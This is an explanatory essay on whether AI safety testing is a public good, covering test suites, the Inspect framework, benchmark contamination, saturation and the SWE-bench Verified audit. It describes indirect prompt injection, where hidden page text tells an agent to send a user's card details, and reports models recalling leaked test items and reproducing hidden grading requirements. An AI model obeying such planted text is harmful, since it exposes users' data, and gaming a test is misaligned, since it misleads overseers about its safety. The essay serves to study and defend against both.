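# AI Safety Testing as a Public Good: Who Benefits, Who Bears the Failures, and Who Should Provide It

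## What safety testing involves and what economists mean by a public good

AI safety testing means finding out what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Some tests resemble exams, with set questions and marks, while in others people spend weeks trying to make a system misbehave. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can use whether or not they have paid. Street lighting is an example. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. If some or all safety testing is a public good, developers (the companies that build and release AI models) may test too little, and somebody else may have to do the testing or pay for it.

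An evaluation is any structured test of a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure what a system can do, in hacking or biology for instance, while others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine a company's safety procedures. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that someone can find and fix the fault. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when the inputs are unusual or hostile.

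### A test for hidden instructions

This section uses one kind of test as an example. An AI agent is a model that can open web pages, fill in forms, send emails and run code, as well as answer questions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a cheap hotel, and one of the hotel pages contains a line of white text on a white background telling AI agents to send the user's card details to a certain address. A human visitor can't see the line, but the agent reads it along with the room prices and may do what it says.

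Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, defines it as an attack that places malicious instructions in the data an agent processes, such as web pages, emails, documents or the output of other software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body since renamed, calls the version aimed at agents "agent hijacking".

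The weakness comes from the way agents work. An agent repeatedly observes a page, reasons about it and takes an action. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for web agents, points out that the record of this loop mixes the user's instruction with text from the pages, and that the agent has no reliable way to treat the instruction as an order and the page text as information. Either can then determine the agent's next action, which can lead to unauthorised payments, leaked information and tampering with third parties' content.

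This problem also exists outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a large measurement study, found that instructions aimed at AI systems are already widespread on real websites and that most are hidden from human readers. Some of these instructions are defensive rather than malicious.

To test for the weakness, a team builds a suite of ordinary tasks, like booking the hotel, and pairs each one with an attacker's goal and a planted text meant to achieve it. The team then runs the agent through the tasks in a mock environment, where a stolen card number does no harm, and scores each run on whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this double scoring in several published suites. One of them, WASP, also separates attacks that made some progress from attacks that reached their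 goal.

Both scores are necessary. An agent that refused to open any web page would resist every attack but be useless. Looking only at the finished task is also not enough. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that may book a flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads through all the steps will notice.

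GPT-4 was vulnerable 24 to 47 per cent of the time on InjecAgent, a test suite from 2024, according to the *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure is little guide to the agents of 2026. A good score on an old suite would also be weak evidence of safety, since attackers invent new tricks. CAISI concluded from its own experiments that such evaluations have to adapt, because red teaming can expose new weaknesses in a system that already withstands the known attacks.

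One way to keep up is to invite the public to help with testing. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a recurring competition in which participants look for hidden instructions that work against leading models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan built the competition with the UK and US government institutes and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

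A single "test" includes the tasks and planted texts, the software that runs them, the scores of one particular model, and any repair that follows. These parts differ in kind, so they need not all be the same sort of good.

### Who does the testing

Developers do most testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Two governments also have prominent institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading models for three years, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to impose requirements on developers. The US institute, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), works through voluntary agreements with companies. Third-party evaluators are organisations that test models but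 are neither the developer nor a government. METR, a nonprofit, studies how much models can do on their own, usually in partnership with the developer, though the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with no company involvement. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Commercial evaluators include Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry benchmark with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, and the consulting firm Accenture, which is placing evaluators inside Anthropic. Academics also test models. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for outside checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field comes to a few dozen organisations worldwide.

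### Rival and excludable

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a bowl of rice but not a symphony. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep people who do not pay from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the economist Paul Samuelson with the modern statement of rivalry, in 1954, and Richard Musgrave with that of excludability, in 1959. Goods fall into four types, depending on which of these properties they have.

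| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a bowl of rice | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea | Public good: street lighting |

Samuelson distinguished only private and public goods. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965 to describe what private associations provide to their members and deny to everyone else. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) recounts how she and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. They had studied resources such as groundwater, which anyone with a well can pump and which each user's pumping depletes.

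The Ostroms also treated rivalry and excludability as matters of degree, which seems right. A film screening is non-rival while seats are empty and becomes rival when they run out. Excludability varies even more, because it depends on technology and law as well as on the good itself. Radio was once a public good because anyone with a set could tune in, but digital technology made it possible to exclude listeners. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police act against theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cars would be non-excludable if locks were very expensive and the law ignored car theft.

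Information is the most important good to classify for testing, and the sources classify it differently. Ostrom lists knowledge among the public goods, with weather forecasts and national defence. Encyclopedia.com's *Public Goods* calls information non-rival but potentially excludable, which would make it a club good whenever someone does exclude others. The two sources differ only on excludability, since knowing a fact doesn't use it up. Whether others can be excluded depends on whether the holder has published the information and on what the law lets others do with it once they have it.

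### What the term does not mean

Economists use "public good" as a technical term, not as praise, although in ordinary speech it means anything that is good for the public. They class a fireworks display as a public good and food as a private one, even though food does people more good. A public good need not please everyone it reaches. Nobody can opt out of national defence, for example, or choose to have less of it than their neighbours.

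Writing on AI sometimes mixes the two senses of "public good". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, set out the economists' four types of good, but they also write that framing AI safety as a global public good would imply that the knowledge and practices behind it should be accessible to everyone. That may be a good view, but it is about how things ought to be. The economic argument depends on whether anyone can in fact exclude non-payers from a given piece of testing.

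Nor does it matter who supplies the good. A state can run a toll road, which is excludable, and a private company can put on a firework display, which is not. The Associated Press article happens to contain a neat pair of government cases. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside and shares the data with the public, so any driver can use the findings. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems perform. Taxpayers fund both, but findings that stay inside the building are not a public good. (Some economists suspect that causation can run the other way: once a government supplies something free, nobody has a reason to invent a means of charging for it, and so it stays public.)

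A public good also differs from a *spillover*, or externality, which is any benefit or harm that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is a harmful spillover, and the pollination of an orchard by a neighbor's bees is a useful one. Every public good has spillovers, since it benefits people who had no part in paying for it, but many spillovers involve no public good. The beekeeper can exclude the orchard by moving the hives, and a bee pollinating one orchard is not pollinating another. Similarly, a developer that tests and repairs its agent may spare a stranger a fraudulent payment, which is a spillover, but the developer can still keep the test itself private.

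### Free riding

Free riding is using a good that others pay for without contributing. In *Public Goods*, the economist Tyler Cowen gives the example of a firework show that people can watch from their own windows. Even if the show is worth ten dollars to each of them, few will pay the organiser that much, so the show may not happen. A cinema mostly avoids this problem because it can turn away people who don't buy a ticket.

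The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people, Bob and Sally, who could pay for a radio station that both would then hear. The station costs 150, and each values it at 100. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building. If they split the cost, each pays 75 and gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing.

Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money. If she contributes, he gets 100 by keeping it and 25 by contributing too. If she does not, he gets 0 by keeping it and −50 by contributing. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they have no station, although both would have preferred to share the cost of one.

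This result depends on the numbers. Had Bob valued the station at 200, he would have paid the whole 150 himself rather than go without. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if some member has enough at stake to provide the good regardless of what the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might have that much at stake in AI safety.

The result also assumes that Bob and Sally cannot make a deal. In the laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes, isolated and anonymous people over-used a shared resource, much as theory predicts, but letting them talk to each other reduced the over-use and left the group better off. Those experiments involved common-pool resources, so they apply only loosely to public goods. Still, the leading AI developers are few and know one another, and they do sometimes share costs. Reflection is co-sponsoring a public contest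 on hidden instructions with other developers, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives support for the wider safety field as a reason, though a company would be likely to say so in any case. Free riding is probably a strong temptation that groups can sometimes resist.

### An invented example

A hypothetical example can show who would pay for a test and who would not. Suppose it costs $5 million to build a suite of the kind described above, which checks whether agents obey instructions hidden in web pages. The suite and its price are invented, but for scale, CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press.

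Six developers, also invented, would gain from the suite. Two are large, with many customers and a lot to lose from an agent that gives away card details, and the suite is worth $4 million to each. The other four are small, and it is worth $1 million to each. "Worth" here means the most a developer would pay for the suite. The figures leave out any gains to the developers' customers or anyone else. They also ignore running costs, so once the suite exists, using it on one more model costs nothing.

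## Which parts of a safety test are public goods

Once somebody has built the hypothetical suite, all six developers can use it without preventing the others from doing so. Street lighting can be shared in the same way, but the suite's builder could restrict access with a password. A test also needs more than the suite: somebody has to devise the method, find experts and computers, and get access to the model. The test then produces a finding about that model and, if the developer acts on it, a lower risk of harm.

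### Methods, software and test items

Once published, the method for testing agents against hidden instructions, with its planted texts and two scores, is a public good. Any number of teams can use it at once, and, patents aside, nobody can easily stop readers from using it.

A lot of the practical know-how behind safety testing is never written down, so outsiders can't use it even if its holders would happily share it. Evaluators need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to audit their calls to models and control the cost, and computers that can host the largest models. Teams tend to work much of this out from scratch, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The institute has now published its own know-how as a free guide.

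The UK AI Security Institute has also given away its testing software, *Inspect*, a framework for writing and running evaluations. Each evaluation has three components. The dataset is usually a table with a prompt in one column and the right answer, or guidance for grading, in the other. The solver gives each prompt to the model. A simple solver just collects the reply, while others run a longer conversation or let the model use tools. The scorer marks the result, either by comparing its text with the right answer or by having a model grade it.

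The documentation uses the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists devised to see whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs. In one item, Noah leaves, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. A tester can run the same file on another company's model by changing a name in the command. For the hidden-instruction suite, the dataset would hold the booking tasks and planted texts, the solver would run the agent in its mock environment, and the scorer would make the two checks.

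The UK AI Safety Institute made its testing platform, Inspect, public on 10 May 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), no state-backed body had previously released an AI safety testing platform for wider use. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, lists Inspect under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code for free. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. These examples come from the institute's own announcement, which is unlikely to feature dissatisfied users, but they show one organisation's spending saving others the same work.

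Software needs upkeep, which users could leave to others, though some do help. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute also still maintains it, and released *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on 26 September. Even with free software, a test isn't free, because the user needs access to a model, usually through an account with its developer, and somewhere to run the agent.

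The test items, meaning the booking tasks and planted texts, are as easy to copy as the software, but whoever wrote them decides whether outsiders can have them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, treat publishing or withholding items as a choice that the evaluator alone controls. Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, describes its own benchmark in *IBIB* (2026). It sets out the protocol but keeps the questions and answers private, and it admits that readers therefore can't check the questions. Readers might well want to, since Iterate.ai has a commercial interest in the field it is measuring.

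Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, call a well-designed frontier benchmark a public good, non-rival and non-excludable "once used as a public standard". This slightly overstates non-excludability, because an organisation can publish everyone's scores and still keep the questions private. The questions are non-rival in that one team's use does not stop another team from using them, but in Esposito and Zhang's own model a benchmark's validity wears out, partly because questions get into training data.

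### Experts, computers and access

Expert labour is a private good, because a biologist who spends an hour writing questions for one evaluator can't spend that hour working for another, and she can refuse to work without pay. Computing time is also a private good, since a chip that is busy with one test is not available for the next. Blomquist and colleagues likewise class computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent as rival and excludable.

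Wages give some idea of how scarce the experts are. Esposito and Zhang studied data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that hires people for AI training and evaluation work. On average, they earned about 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 per cent for those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. The figures come from a single platform and cover law, medicine, engineering and finance, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of a safety tester. But they suggest that an evaluator cannot replace a few very good question writers with many cheaper ones.

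A public good, such as a firework display, can be made from private goods, such as gunpowder. Similarly, most of the $5 million for the hypothetical test suite would go on staff and machines, which anyone with the money can hire or buy on the market.

Access to an unreleased model is harder to classify, but it is probably best thought of as a club good that gets crowded. It is excludable because the developer decides who gets in. Several evaluators can test the same model at once, so access is not fully rival. But each evaluator takes up computing time and the attention of the developer's staff, often in a short period before release, and each outsider with deep access may add to the risk of a leak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more scrutiny, and acknowledges some trade-offs with security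 and efficiency. Secure facilities for outside testers could ease these trade-offs, although what developers have in place lags behind what is technically possible.

### Findings and lower risk

Suppose the test shows that one developer's agent obeys instructions in white text. Like other information, the finding is non-rival, but whoever holds it can keep it secret. It becomes a public good if someone publishes it. A private finding can still do a lot of good, because the developer needs only to hear of the problem to fix it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

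The repair benefits two groups. Customers get a safer agent, and the developer can exclude everyone else from that benefit. The second group is people who never dealt with the developer, such as the owner of a website that the agent would otherwise have tampered with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people whose likeness appears in intimate images made without their consent. A developer whose model refuses to make such images protects these people whether or not they pay, and could not practically withdraw the protection from particular individuals.

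Protecting one stranger is only a spillover. But if most agents resisted hidden instructions, planting them might no longer be worth the effort, and the web would become safer for everyone, including people who have never used an agent. One person's benefit from that safety would not reduce anyone else's, so the general reduction in risk is a public good in the strict sense.

| Part of the test | Rival? | Excludable? | Type of good |
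|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | No | No | Public good |
| Open testing software | No | No | Public good that needs upkeep |
| Published test items | Not to copy, though they lose value | No | Public good that wears out |
| Withheld test items | No | Yes | Club good |
| Expert labour and computing time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Access to an unreleased model | Partly | Yes | Club good that gets crowded |
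| Unpublished finding about one model | No | Yes | Club good |
| Published finding about one model | No | No | Public good |
| Lower risk for customers | No | Yes | Club good |
| Lower risk for everyone else | No | No | Public good |

### Three levels of AI safety

In March 2025 Blomquist and colleagues tried to classify AI safety as a whole and concluded that it has several layers. The technical level includes the safety and reliability of AI systems, which they compare to clean air, as well as open evaluation tools, testing frameworks and safety protocols. They add that people have to make and maintain these things, unlike clean air. The knowledge level covers scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. They suggest that wider participation makes this knowledge more valuable, but that the expertise to apply it is concentrated in particular institutions and regions. The institutional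 level covers governance frameworks, best practices and plans for responding to incidents. One organisation can copy another's plan without making it less useful, although the specialists who carry it out may be rival.

Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish the final good, a world with safe AI systems, from the tools that help produce it. The tools may be rival or excludable even if the final good is neither, which is consistent with the table.

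They argue that markets may under-provide safety because a company cannot capture all the benefit of its own safety measures and can free ride on those of others. This seems right for the public goods in the table, but it gives no reason to expect a shortage of, for example, computing time for testing if someone is willing to pay for it.

It also matters how people's efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns. In a "single best-shot" problem, one breakthrough can serve everybody. In a "weakest link" problem, the most vulnerable participant determines how safe everyone is. In an "aggregate" problem, many contributions have to accumulate. A testing method is close to a best shot, because one very good test suite for hidden instructions would serve all six invented developers, and five more would mostly duplicate it. Lowering the risk is closer to a weakest-link problem.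 If five developers repair their agents and the sixth doesn't, the public is still exposed to the sixth, even if that developer is in another country.

Their main caveat is that safety work and capability work are often entangled. Some safety measures require advanced capabilities, and some produce them, so sharing a safety advance may also spread something dangerous or commercially valuable. They list work that is clearly separable from capability work, such as monitoring tools, shutdown mechanisms and incident plans, and work that is not, such as technical alignment research and reliability improvements. Evaluation appears on both lists, with protocols for assessing safety properties counted as separable and frameworks that depend on sophisticated AI reasoning counted as entangled.

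The hidden-instruction suite shows how hard it is to draw this line. Nobody can learn from the suite how to build a more powerful agent. But a developer that uses it to train an agent to stick to its user's instructions ends up with a more reliable product, which customers will want anyway. Entanglement therefore gives developers a commercial reason to do some safety work, which weakens the case that the market will neglect it. It also gives them a reason not to share the results, and it lets them present ordinary product improvement as a contribution to safety, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing".

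Among the open questions they list at the end is whether patents and trade secrets can make the benefits of robustness measures and testing frameworks excludable, while nobody can be excluded from the consequences of failures. This appears to be the case. A developer can keep its test suite, test items and findings to itself, but a badly tested agent can still harm strangers.

Some of this literature uses "robustness" in another sense. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, writes that robustness "exhibits the classic structure of a public good", meaning the ability of policies and institutions to keep working when their assumptions fail. The quotation therefore doesn't directly support treating robustness tests as public goods. A robust agent ignores the white text on the hotel page. If thousands of agents obey it, an institution that is robust in Mengesha's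 sense knows whom to warn, which services to suspend and who decides.

Mengesha uses the label because the benefits of preparedness are spread over many people while the costs fall on a few. That makes free riding likely, but it isn't quite the economists' test for a public good. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for responding to particular emergencies. Access to the plans might be restricted to those involved, which would make the plans a club good, even though the whole population would benefit from a competent response.

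### Is AI safety a public good?

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) argue briefly that safety is a public good. They call a system safe if people can steer it and it inhibits clear misuse. They argue that safety is non-excludable because people benefit from a system's safe operation without paying for it, and non-rival because there is no limit to how many can benefit. Developers therefore have an incentive to free ride on one another's work, especially the expensive collection of data that makes models safer. The paper is mainly a proposal for a public trust that would control training data and license it to developers. Chan and colleagues propose that the trust should also fund and publish data that makes models safer.

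The premise that safety is non-rival is the easier one to accept. Experts and computers are rival, but they are inputs to safety, not safety itself.

Excludability is a bigger problem. A developer can collect safety data, such as people's judgments about which of a model's answers are harmful, and keep it so that competitors can't free ride on it. Chan and colleagues, who have this sort of data in mind, are right that the benefit to bystanders is non-excludable, but that doesn't make the data non-excludable. The same is true of test items and findings. In most of these cases, somebody can exclude others and chooses whether to do so. For example, Iterate.ai chose to withhold its questions, while a British minister chose to release Inspect, which the government could have kept for its own staff.

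This choice affects both whether anyone can afford to build a test and who can use it. No developer in the example values the suite at the $5 million it costs to build, so if it will be free to all, each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. If the builder can exclude non-payers and charges just under $1 million, all six developers buy, and the builder takes in almost $6 million, which covers the cost. But the builder earns more by charging just under $4 million. The two large developers still buy, for almost $8 million in total, while the four small ones go without, even though letting them use the suite would cost nothing extra.

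Another objection is that a finding about one model mainly helps its owner and its users. If an evaluator shows that one developer's agent leaks card details, the developer can repair it and keep its customers, so it has good reason to pay for the test. Competitors with quite different agents may learn little from the result. This objection is persuasive for routine checks on a single product, so a good deal of testing should happen without public support.

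That argument is less persuasive when a test uncovers a new kind of attack. Agents share the same basic weakness, so a trick that works on one is worth trying on the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* also says that, without shared assessment, it is hard to compare companies' safety practices, so a risk common to all of them may go unnoticed until something fails. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats safety research as work that has large upfront costs and benefits outsiders, and describes joint research by insurers or AI companies as "essentially a public good". That is fair if the results are published, but if the members kept them to themselves, the research would be a club good. Either way, the description suits the search for new attacks and defences much better than repeated runs of a familiar test suite.

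The argument also depends on how safety affects what customers buy. If customers abandoned unsafe products, developers would lose money by cutting corners, and each would have to do its own safety work whatever the others did. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say it needs more study. They think it plausible that people will keep using a product because it is useful, even after it has been shown to enable misuse. Their example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in 2023, ahead of its major competitors, and which then behaved aggressively and manipulatively. That single episode is weak evidence about what businesses buy in 2026.

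Even buyers who care about safety may find it hard to recognise. Dave and colleagues describe the capabilities of AI models as a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge their quality directly. An agent that has never leaked anything may be safe, or it may just not have visited a web page that would make it leak data. Buyers therefore rely on scores, and independent tests can help them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists support for purchasing decisions among the uses of third-party evaluation. Good public tests could make developers compete on safety, at least on the kinds that buyers want for themselves. A company choosing an agent to book its travel will pay to protect its own card details, but it has much less reason to pay extra to keep the agent from interfering with a stranger's website.

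## How benchmarks lose value as they are used

Test scores help buyers only if safer agents score higher, and an open benchmark's scores track safety less well over time. Suppose the builder of the invented hidden-instruction suite publishes all its booking tasks and planted texts online. The files are then a public good, but people want the suite in order to learn how safe agents are, and one developer can spoil its scores for everyone else.

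If a developer trains its agent on the planted texts, whether on purpose or because they were in the web pages it collected, the agent's score goes up, although it may still obey an instruction with different wording. Customers who learn that this happens will trust all high scores less, including those of developers who kept the suite out of their training data. The developer that trained on the suite gets the full benefit of its higher score but bears only part of the damage. Because the files are public, nobody can easily stop a developer from using them this way. This makes the suite's value as a measure a common-pool resource, like the groundwater Ostrom studied.

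The comparison has limits. Six developers can run the suite as often as they like without reducing its value, as long as they don't train on it or tune their agents to it. Some of the decline would also happen without overuse, because agents improve and tasks that once separated good agents from bad ones become easy for all of them.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone cheating. A team publishes a benchmark, other people copy the questions into web pages and code repositories, and a developer collects those copies along with much of the rest of the web. The model then learns some of the answers during training, so its score partly reflects memory.

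*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of benchmark leakage. The researchers studied four public base models, which have been through the main stage of training but not the later tuning. They gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark, followed by a question, and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers, though none of these were in the input. One model reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any options and the reference answer all matched.

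By that measure, 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked into Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, and so had 85 per cent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the figures were 9 per cent and zero. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those items without having seen them. But the method misses any item that a model has learned but doesn't recite.

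A leak doesn't always do much damage. In a controlled experiment on a mathematics test, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further training on fresh data diluted the effect of the leaked problems. The models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for the leading ones.

### Optimising for the score

A developer can also raise its score without training on any test items. It can write practice questions in the same style, tune the model to the expected answer format, or guess what the marking software rewards. One way to detect this is to change the test slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports such a check on 89 coding tasks, in which the requirements or starting code were changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 per cent of the original tasks and 68.0 per cent of the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved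 75.8 and 62.5 per cent. Part of the drop could be because the altered tasks are harder.

This sort of tuning can be hard to tell from a leak. One task in another coding benchmark asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden marking tests check. It produced apparent hidden rules like these while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the figures are approximate.

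Practising for a safety test can be useful, since an agent trained to resist hidden instructions may well become more robust. It becomes a problem if the agent learns only the patterns in one test suite, such as ignoring white text on a white background, and still obeys an instruction in an image caption.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The index is near 1 when the top five models are too close to separate and near 0 when they are clearly apart.

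Of the 60 text-based benchmarks scored on the index, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning a score of at least 0.7. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of test items. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and those with more test items less so, though the trend with age was modest and not statistically significant on its own.

The total of 29 depends a good deal on how one calculates the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. For an invented benchmark with 400 items, on which the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best 90, their method counts 20 items and gives an index of 0.95, which is very high. Counting all 400 would give 0.38, which is moderate. In their own checks, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category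 when they used the full number of items. The order from most to least saturated barely changed, so the ranking is more reliable than the total.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, scores near its ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. If all six invented developers' agents resisted every planted text, the scores alone would not be enough to tell whether the agents were safe or the suite was out of date.

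### A model of the decline

Esposito and Zhang put these processes into a small model. Every AI system has a true quality, which the public can't observe, and a benchmark score, which it can:

score = quality + bias + noise ÷ B

Bias is any predictable gap between score and quality, such as the boost from leaked items. Noise is random error. B is the validity of the benchmark, and the larger it is, the less the noise matters. It is a sum over all the test items:

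B = sum of [weight × φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)]

Weight is how much an item counts, and capability is the level of the best current models. The function φ measures how well an item separates those models. It peaks when difficulty equals capability, because an item that they all pass or all fail doesn't separate them. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, whether through leaks or tuning to the format.

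As a hypothetical example, suppose the hidden-instruction suite has 100 items, each with a weight of 1. On release, 40 of them help separate the leading agents, so φ is 1 for those and 0 for the other 60. The useful items have an exposure of 0.25, so B is 40 × (1 − 0.25), or 30. Later, only 10 items are still useful and their exposure has risen to 0.5, so B falls to 10 × (1 − 0.5), or 5.

The variance of the noise term is proportional to 1 ÷ B², so it has risen by a factor of (30 ÷ 5)², or 36. If a typical error was one point at the start, it is now six points, and a four-point lead that was once informative could easily be luck. This illustrates Esposito and Zhang's first proposition, that scores become less precise signals of quality as validity declines. Their second is that, as models improve, the remaining validity comes increasingly from items near the limit of what models can do.

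Most of the damage in this example comes from better agents. Losing 30 useful items to better agents would have raised the variance 16-fold even if exposure had stayed at 0.25, while the extra exposure alone would have raised it only 2.25-fold. With other invented numbers, exposure could do more of the damage. But only exposure resembles overpumping a shared well, so the common-pool comparison doesn't explain the whole decline.

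The factor of 36 also shouldn't be taken too literally, because it assumes that the noise is divided by B. In ordinary sampling, variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so if B is read as the number of questions that still work, the same decline in B would raise the variance six-fold. Esposito and Zhang also note that data are still needed on how item difficulty changes in real benchmarks.

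A bigger weakness is that the model treats bias separately from B and barely describes how bias grows. A bias that favours one developer makes the ranking wrong, as ERNIE's fall from first to last suggests, whereas noise only makes it uncertain.

### Why replacement items cost more

If only items near the frontier are useful, replacements have to get harder as models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. They conclude, in their third proposition, that keeping a benchmark valid gets more expensive as models get better.

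Their reason is that few people can write very hard items. The writer needs deep knowledge of the field, including judgment that nobody can reduce to rules. She also has to find an answer that other experts will accept, perhaps on a question where they disagree. And she has to know enough about AI models to foresee how one might get the right answer without understanding the problem. Less expert writers, however many, would mostly produce items that the leading models answer easily.

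The labour data come from the hiring platform micro1. Esposito and Zhang found that the wage premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This is decent evidence that clients pay extra for scarce judgment, but it doesn't show that the price of a useful test item has risen over time. Showing that would require several years of prices for comparable items.

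Esposito and Zhang also have ties to micro1. The company's page for their paper lists Mark Esposito as its chief economist and Liu Zhang as affiliated with Harvard University. Both also wrote a related paper, *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), with micro1's founder and chief executive. Micro1 sells "frontier evaluations" to AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that expert evaluation is scarce and deserves sustained investment. These ties are a reason to look for support from other sources, though they don't make the argument wrong.

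### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Some support for this comes from OpenAI's effort to maintain a benchmark. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults from open-source projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the code as it stood at the time, and passes if its repair satisfies tests that it can't see.

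In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the sample, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

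OpenAI audited problems that its model kept failing, so 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500, and the 362 problems it did not cover may have faults too.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models about each problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out anything that OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorised. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the task description, for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This is strong evidence that each model had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

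The faulty tests and the leaks make each other worse. If a test requires something that the problem description leaves out, a model that remembers the answer will pass, while a skilled model that doesn't will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required.

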